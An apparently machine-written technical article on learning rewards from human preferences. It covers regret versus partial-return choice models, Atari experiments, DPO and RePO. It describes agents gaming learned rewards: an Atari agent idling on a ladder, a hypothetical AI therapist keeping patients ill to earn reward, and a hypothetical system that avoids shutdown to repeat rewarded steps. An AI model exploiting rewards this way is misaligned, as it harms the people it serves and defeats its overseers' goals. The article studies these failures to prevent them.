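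Each step in the common state gives 1.12 less reward than the average, and the wait there lasts 15 steps, so the middle state is worth 15 × 1.12, or about 16.8, more than the common state. The step in the middle state gives 2.12 less than the average, so the goal is worth 2.12 more than the middle state.

| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Relative value (common state set to 0) | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
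| Share of time under the best policy | 15/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 |

If the program uses the relative values as rewards, the agent earns 16.8 per step by staying in the middle state. Going round earns (16.8 + 18.9)/17, or about 2.1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1.

Much less conflation has the same effect. The learned reward for the middle state is $-(1-\beta) + 16.8\beta$, and the agent prefers to stay there once this exceeds the average learned reward from going round, which happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.126. The learned reward is then only 1.24 for the middle state and 19.9 for the goal, but the agent can collect the smaller reward on every step and the larger one only once every 17 steps.

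Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems:

- **Slight conflation is enough.** For any minimum degree of conflation above 0, the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$, for example, a degree of about 0.002 is sufficient.
- **Reward learning can produce complete conflation.** Suppose people with some value function $V$ choose between single moves that start in the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. With unlimited data, a program that assumes partial return learns $V$ plus a constant.
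- **The combination causes the worst behaviour.** If people's values are $V_*$ and the program learns from such comparisons in the three-state task, the agent's average reward is −1 whenever $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, this only requires $M$ to be above about 1.08.

The theorem about reward learning has a simple proof. People score a move by adding the reward of the state it leaves to the value of the state it reaches. The program gives each state one learned reward and scores a move by adding the learned rewards of the two states. The two moves being compared leave the same state, so that state's reward cancels when their scores are subtracted, both for people and for the program. To match people's choices, the difference between the learned rewards of the two states reached must therefore equal the difference between their values. In the example,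 the program needs only two kinds of comparison: staying in the common state against reaching the middle state, and staying in the middle state against reaching the goal.

With longer fragments, the program learns a mixture of rewards and values. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in this case too, but their theorem about reward learning covers only single moves, and their other two theorems cover only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that learned rewards in real applications are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

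They expect problems in other tasks where, as in the example, the agent cannot often visit the states with high rewards but can spend a lot of time in states with high value and below-average reward. The corridor lacks the first property if the agent can stay at the goal forever. Using the corridor's values as rewards would give the agent a reward between −4 and −1 per step on the way and 0 at the goal, so it would still go there.

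Shutting down an AI system has both properties. If a person's ultimate goal is for the system to shut down, each step towards shutdown has a high value. If a program learns to reward those steps, the system can earn more reward by staying on and repeating them than by shutting down. Marklund and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical example and have not tested it.

### Why one mistake is harmless and the other is not

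People who judge by regret and people who look ahead can make identical choices. When choosing whether the agent should stay in the middle state or move to the goal, someone who judges by regret scores staying at −2.12 and moving at 0. Someone who looks ahead scores staying at −1 + 16.8 and moving at −1 + 18.9. The difference is 2.12 for both, so both choose moving 89 per cent of the time.

When outcomes are certain, choices between single moves from the same state determine only how much better one action is than another in that state. A program can therefore fit them equally well with any reward function of the form

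$$\hat r(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + b(s)$$

where $b(s)$ is an arbitrary number for each state. The table shows two reward functions that explain the same choices.

| Learned reward in the middle state | Advantages, $b = 0$ | Value of the state reached, $b = 18.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | −2.1 | 16.8 |
| Moving to the goal | 0 | 18.9 |

Staying leaves the agent in the same state, so it can stay repeatedly. This lowers its total reward if the advantages are used as rewards, and raises it greatly if the values are used. An agent that picks the action with the highest number in each state moves on in both cases, but an agent that maximises its total reward may keep staying when the values are used.

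The form of the reward function can determine $b$. The program in Marklund and colleagues' theorem assigns one reward to each state and none to actions, so it cannot learn the advantages. Such a program would learn values even from people who judge by regret if outcomes are certain, the true rewards depend only on the state, and both moves in every pair start in the same state. Knox and colleagues' reassuring result therefore depends on the program being able to learn a separate number for each action.

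Comparing fragments that start in different states can also determine $b$. People who judge by regret rate moving on from the middle state and trying to leave the common state equally, because each is the best action available in its state. Their choices force $b$ to be the same everywhere, which is harmless in a task that never ends. People who look ahead much prefer fragments that start and end in the middle state to those that start and end in the common state. The program then assigns a large reward to the middle state, and more comparisons of this kind only make that estimate more certain.

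Feedback from people can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues describe a study by Ho and colleagues (2015) in which people rewarded and punished an agent. The people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one, which resembles an advantage. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could learn to stay in unrewarding states. This may be because people praise a good action with a positive number, whereas an exact advantage would give it 0 and avoid the problem.

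### Stuck on the ladder

The best-known examples of this behaviour come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The team added recordings of an expert player to the agent's training and tested the extended 2017 method on nine games. The program again scored each 25-step clip by adding up its rewards. After a successful run, the team froze the learned reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

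In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained while fresh comparisons kept arriving. Their learned reward rose as their game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues report that in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to climb on the way to a key. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

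Van Roy's lecture notes credit the ladder case to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and describe it as the result of human choices, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among the seven games in that paper. The choices in Ibarz and colleagues' experiment probably came from a program standing in for the human rater, because the team froze the reward function from the best of several runs and had only one run with human answers to examine in this way. The program compared clips by the points scored in them and did not account for what came after them.

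The ladder case therefore shows what can happen when a learned reward function rewards progress towards a goal, but it is weak evidence that a wrong choice model was responsible, because there are other possible causes. A clip's total does not show which frame earned the points, so the learned reward can arrive slightly too early. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the game's points better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they think agents exploited this imprecise timing. In some runs, the program also automatically labelled the expert's clips as preferred to the early agent's, whatever their scores. This could have trained the reward function to reward the route to the key.

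Early rewards can also be useful. When Christiano and colleagues gave their simulated robots 1,400 comparisons from a program, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The team suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

The runs with human raters are more relevant to the choice model. Ibarz and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they could see in the clip, but the raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Agents trained on the resulting rewards kept repeating useless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In these cases, the raters seem to have rewarded a means to the goal, and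 the agent pursued it even when doing so worked against the goal.

Training on human answers gave clearly worse results than training on the program's answers in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, similar results in most other games, and better results in BeamRider, where the raters' hints probably helped. The raters also gave wrong answers 5 to 10 per cent of the time, which significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The results are consistent with harm from a wrong choice model, but they do not separate it from the effects of the raters' hints and errors.

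Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward function. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. If comparisons continue during training, raters can mark down such behaviour as it appears.

New comparisons help when the program has too little data, but Marklund and colleagues' theorem already assumes unlimited data. If raters always expect the agent to go on to the goal, they will keep rating the middle state highly, however long the agent has been there. As Assmus and colleagues' model would predict, they may stop if they notice that the agent never moves on.

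### From small mistakes to large losses

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a more general test of how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. The test used simulated people with various systematic biases, and compared a program that was given the type of bias with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. The program that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

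*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that small biases designed for the purpose can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned rewards. Under assumptions the authors consider reasonable, however, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the rewards.

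However, nearly accurate rewards can still produce bad behaviour. In the three-state task, raising the degree of conflation from 0.12 to 0.13 hardly changes the learned rewards, but the agent's true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1. In the corridor, by contrast, replacing the rewards with advantages leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A designer therefore needs to know both how large the errors are and which ones change the agent's behaviour.

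In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study programs that learn from demonstrations. For each standard model of behaviour, they look for the exact conditions under which a program can tolerate a mistake in the model.

How often the mistake occurs also matters. Shi and colleagues' limit on losses, given earlier, is useful when mistakes are occasional. If a wrong choice model shifts the choice probabilities by 0.1 in every episode, the total error is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing at the same rate. The agent could then keep losing about the same amount in every episode, however long it trains, without exceeding the limit.

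## Whether the problem arises for language models

To fine-tune a large language model, developers usually collect choices between two answers to the same prompt, fit a reward function to those choices with the logit model, and train the language model to write answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, often the same model before this training. The three choice models make the same predictions when an answer is the whole task. When the answer is one turn of a conversation or one step of an AI agent's job, their predictions can differ, as they do for clips of a robot.

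### When an answer is the whole task

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and the task ends when the answer does. Two complete answers to one prompt therefore start in the same state, involve no random transitions, and have no reward left to come when they end. As explained earlier, the regret and bootstrapped return models then make the same predictions as the partial return model.

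Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt is worth 5, and a rater compares answers worth 4 and 2. The two answers have partial returns of 4 and 2, bootstrapped returns of 4 and 2, and regrets of 1 and 3. The difference is 2 in every case, so all three choice models predict that the rater picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time.

Many developers simplify further and treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note that training does not quite work this way. The reinforcement learning algorithm still picks one token at a time and learns a value for each partial answer, although the learned reward is given only at the last token. The mismatch doesn't affect the choice model, because raters never judge a partial answer.

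Two dangers described earlier also do not arise in the single-action view. The language model gives one answer per prompt, so it cannot collect a reward repeatedly by staying at an intermediate step, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Raters can still make mistakes, disagree or miss what the language model did, but switching between the three choice models would not fix these problems.

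### When an answer is one turn of many

The argument fails if something the rater cares about happens after the answer. For example, the customers in the shopping experiment first rated the chatbot before they knew whether their product had the feature they wanted. In a conversation, an answer also affects what the user says next.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program but leaves out an important detail. Guessing at a fix is worth 2 immediately and leads to a conversation worth another 1 on average. Asking about the detail is worth nothing immediately but leads to a conversation worth 5, so asking is better, by 5 to 3. A rater who counts only the immediate value of the reply picks the guess 88 per cent of the time, while a rater who judges by regret, or who also counts the conversation that follows, picks the question 88 per cent of the time.

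Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for ChatGPT and for Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. Both hold conversations, but their developers trained them as if each answer were the whole task. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, so nothing after the answer counts. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if raters judge by partial return, because someone who wants a good conversation cares about the total reward over all its turns. With a discount factor of 0, the chatbot would learn to guess at the fix. As explained earlier, choices between single steps cannot reveal a better discount factor under partial return.

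The same recipe makes sense if raters judge by regret. The developers would run the same code, but it would learn optimal advantages instead of rewards, with −2 for the guess and 0 for the question. A chatbot that always picks the answer with the highest advantage does as well as possible over the whole conversation, because the raters have already taken the consequences into account. The discount factor no longer matters. Knox and colleagues think this gives a more consistent account of a method that has produced very capable language models.

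This account is hard to test on chatbots. The code is the same under both interpretations, so a good chatbot is not proof that its raters judged by regret. The human choices that Knox and colleagues collected came from a delivery game, not from chatbot ratings. The account doesn't require raters to judge by regret, because when both answers follow the same conversation, a rater who looks ahead with accurate values makes the same choices as one who judges by regret. It does require the raters' forecasts to be right. For example, if they wrongly believe that questions annoy users, the chatbot learns to guess what users want instead of asking them.

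The problem returns if developers use the learned scores as rewards and add them up over a conversation. Suppose the program scores every answer to an angry message 3 points too high. Comparing answers to the same message cannot reveal this error, because it raises all their scores equally. A chatbot that picks the best answer to each message is unaffected, but one that maximises the total score could gain points by making users angry. The extra 3 points are an example of the arbitrary number for each state described in the previous section, which is harmless only while the agent compares actions within a state.

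Knox and colleagues also warn against confusing turns with tokens. In a conversation, the action is the whole answer, since that is what the user responds to. Developers have the model choose its tokens one by one because there are far too many possible answers to compare directly. They could still do this under the regret interpretation, using the whole answer's advantage in place of its reward.

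### Direct Preference Optimization

Many developers no longer fit a separate reward function. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and other researchers introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the choices directly. It starts from the same goal as the usual recipe. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the model $\pi$ should maximise the average of

$$r(x, y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

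where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from it. The best model under this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$, then divides by a number $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

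The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to that prompt. The program can therefore put the first term into the logit model as the score and adjust the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Contrastive Preference Learning, described earlier, uses the same kind of substitution without a reference model.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the logit model predicts the chosen answer with probability 0.88 when the two log-ratios differ by 20. If each answer has 100 tokens, raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer by about 10 per cent and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected answer by about 10 per cent produces this difference.

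This derivation treats an answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues later showed that the same loss follows if every token is an action. A language model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In entropy-regularised control, a formula of the same form converts action values into the optimal policy. Any language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward function over tokens, and DPO searches for a model whose reward function fits the raters' choices.

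If the best model adds token $a$ to text $s$ and so produces text $s'$, then

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where the values include the penalties still to come. The right-hand side is the original reward with potential-based shaping, and it equals the advantage of the token. Over several tokens, the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

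When people choose between complete answers to the same prompt, only the answers' total rewards can affect the choice, so DPO can learn the best model for any reward function over tokens.

If developers apply DPO to unfinished work, the value of the last state remains in the score, which then has the form of negated deterministic regret. Suppose raters see only the first few steps of two agents' attempts at the same job. DPO models their choices correctly if they judge by regret, or by the reward so far plus an accurate estimate of the last state's value, but not if they judge by the reward so far alone. Another difficulty arises when a user or a website can respond in several ways. The next state's value in the formula is then an average over the possible responses, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. A rater who compares two finished conversations may prefer the one in which the user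 happened to be more helpful, although DPO's score excludes that luck.

Rafailov and colleagues tested their interpretation on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In one post, someone was offered \$38,000 for an entry-level job. The team changed a correct summary to describe a \$250,000 offer for a management job. The model had learned from choices between whole summaries, but its token scores picked out both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. This is a promising sign that training on whole answers can teach a model which parts matter, but the evidence is a few examples, and the team calls for larger studies.

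Rafailov and colleagues also let the model search for high-scoring summaries by developing several candidates at once. With five candidates, the summaries beat the dataset's human-preferred ones 10 to 15 per cent more often, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, they became much longer and won less often. They interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward, which can happen even when each answer is a complete task.

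Their analysis also explains why DPO often makes the chosen answers less probable during training. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is −0.22. This average is never above zero. Developers often prepare the reference model by training it on the chosen answers, so the average log-ratio of those answers has to fall as the model moves away from it. An answer can therefore have a negative log-ratio even if raters liked it.

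### Scoring answers by regret

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge a partial line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They propose a method called RePO (Regret-based Preference Optimization), which scores each token or reasoning step by

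$$\text{regret}(s, a) = V^*(s) - Q^\mu(s, a)$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer. RePO's regret assumes that $\mu$ continues after the step, while the regret of Knox and colleagues assumes that the agent acts optimally from then on. Suppose a half-finished solution is worth 10 if the best model completes it, but a weak model that has just taken the best next step will get only 6 on average. Knox and colleagues' regret for that step is 0, while RePO's is 4. RePO therefore compares the step with the best possible decision, but it also assumes, as *SP3O* does, that people expect the agent to carry on as before.

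Kim and colleagues prove that this regret has two parts:

$$\text{regret}(s, a) = -\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \alpha D(s, a)$$

The first part is the negative of DPO's score for the step. In the second part, $D(s,a)$ measures how much the writer's probabilities are likely to differ from the best model's over the rest of the answer, with later differences discounted. It is zero if the writer would continue exactly as the best model would. The training loss is again cross-entropy, and each answer's score is the sum of the negated regrets of its steps.

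Calculating $D$ exactly would require the writer to continue from every point in every answer. Kim and colleagues instead use the rest of the recorded answer as a single sample. They average the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the writer's over the remaining tokens. A simpler version, RePO_det, is for data that doesn't include the writer's probabilities. It assumes that the writer gave each token it wrote a probability of 1.

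This estimate gives extra weight to the end of an answer, because a late token is part of the "rest of the answer" for every token before it. If the scores are summed over 100 tokens, the last token's log-probability counts about six times as much as the first's. Whether or not people judge by regret, the extra weight could help with maths problems, where the final result usually comes last.

The team fine-tuned two small Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general questions, four other Qwen models wrote answers to 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored them. Each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three. For maths, a program made more than 60,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The table compares RePO with DPO and with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad and draws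 on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the tuned model's answers to another model's. GSM8K and MATH measure the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 1.7B | 25.8 | 38.9 | 43.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
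| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row, but KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and on all five maths tests with the larger model. KTO does not assume that people judge by regret, so a method can improve on DPO by this much without that assumption. The setup of the maths comparison also favoured RePO, because the team tuned training settings only for its own methods and gave them a learning rate ten times as high as the others'. The size of RePO's gain over DPO is also uncertain, because in another of the paper's tables the larger model trained with DPO solves 63.7 per cent of the MATH problems, which would reduce RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8.

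Kim and colleagues did test partial answers in one experiment, removing the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and adding pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. These pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score by 5.2 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger one, but changed RePO's by less than half a point. They conclude that RePO already tends to penalize unfinished reasoning, as they say people do.

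GPT-5-mini or a program supplied all the labels, so none of these results shows how people judge. The formula would also be hard for human raters to apply. It judges each step by what the model writing the answer was likely to do next, so the same finished answer scores lower if a less reliable model wrote it, and raters who see only the text usually don't know which model that was.

### Comparing turns and steps

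An agent that browses the web and then writes a report takes many steps before anyone sees the result. One option is to have the user compare finished reports and to train on everything the agent did. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO could learn good ways of searching for information from such comparisons, and propose extending it to conversations with several turns. In their formulation, people choose by the total reward of the whole job. People therefore don't have to predict work they haven't seen, but there is only one choice to learn from for a long series of steps, as in the insulin experiment.

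Judging individual steps gives more detailed feedback, but the judgments can again depend on what is expected to come after each step. Policy-Labeled Preference Learning, a 2025 method that Kim and colleagues built on, assumes that people judge by regret and records which policy produced each fragment, mainly to avoid confusing a bad policy with bad luck. RePO adapts this approach to language models, where there is no such luck because adding a given token always produces the same text.

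Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaces the human rater with a program that repeatedly continues a maths solution from a given step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. The resulting label estimates the value of having reached that step. Kim and colleagues object that developers often treat such labels as rewards for the step itself, although the labels depend on what comes later.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 1 after the third. Adding up these labels would give the solution a score of 2.3. If the model restated the second step before moving on to the third, the chance would stay at 0.8 and the total would rise to 3.1. Potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential, avoids this by scoring each step by the change in that chance, so the restatement scores 0.

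### A hypothetical AI therapist

Marklund and colleagues use a hypothetical AI therapist to show how rewards for progress could go wrong in a conversation. The therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may feel compelled to wash their hands or check locks repeatedly. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers the compulsion and tries to resist acting on it, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer.

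In the example, a program learns a reward function from choices between transcripts of sessions with professional therapists. Raters prefer transcripts in which the patient resists for a short time, because this is a step towards recovery. A program that ignores the raters' expectation of recovery may learn to reward the short exercise for its own sake. An AI therapist with this reward function could collect no more reward once the patient recovers and treatment ends.

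Suppose the learned reward is 1 for each session with a one-minute exercise or other partial progress, and 20 for the session that completes the recovery. Curing the patient in 12 sessions earns 31. Repeating the one-minute exercise for 40 sessions earns 40 and leaves the patient ill. The danger is the same as in the three-state task, because the real goal can be reached only once and the step towards it can be repeated.

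Marklund and colleagues have not built such a therapist. They expect that a well-meaning provider would notice this behaviour and correct it, but the system might then pursue another intermediate goal that needed its own correction. They would therefore prefer a method that separates goals from means in the first place.

The failure also depends on the system adding up rewards over many sessions. Suppose raters instead compared replies at the same point in the treatment, and the system always gave the reply with the highest score. For a patient who can already resist for a minute, raters who understand the therapy would prefer a reply that asks for two minutes. Even a very high score from the program for that stage of treatment would not lead the system to hold the patient back. But the system would then rely entirely on the raters' knowledge of what helps patients recover. Knox and colleagues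 give this as one reason to want a reward function that works across turns, which a system could use to learn from long-term results. They describe learning one under the regret model as a research challenge, because the repeated calculations described earlier are hard for tasks as complex as a language model's.
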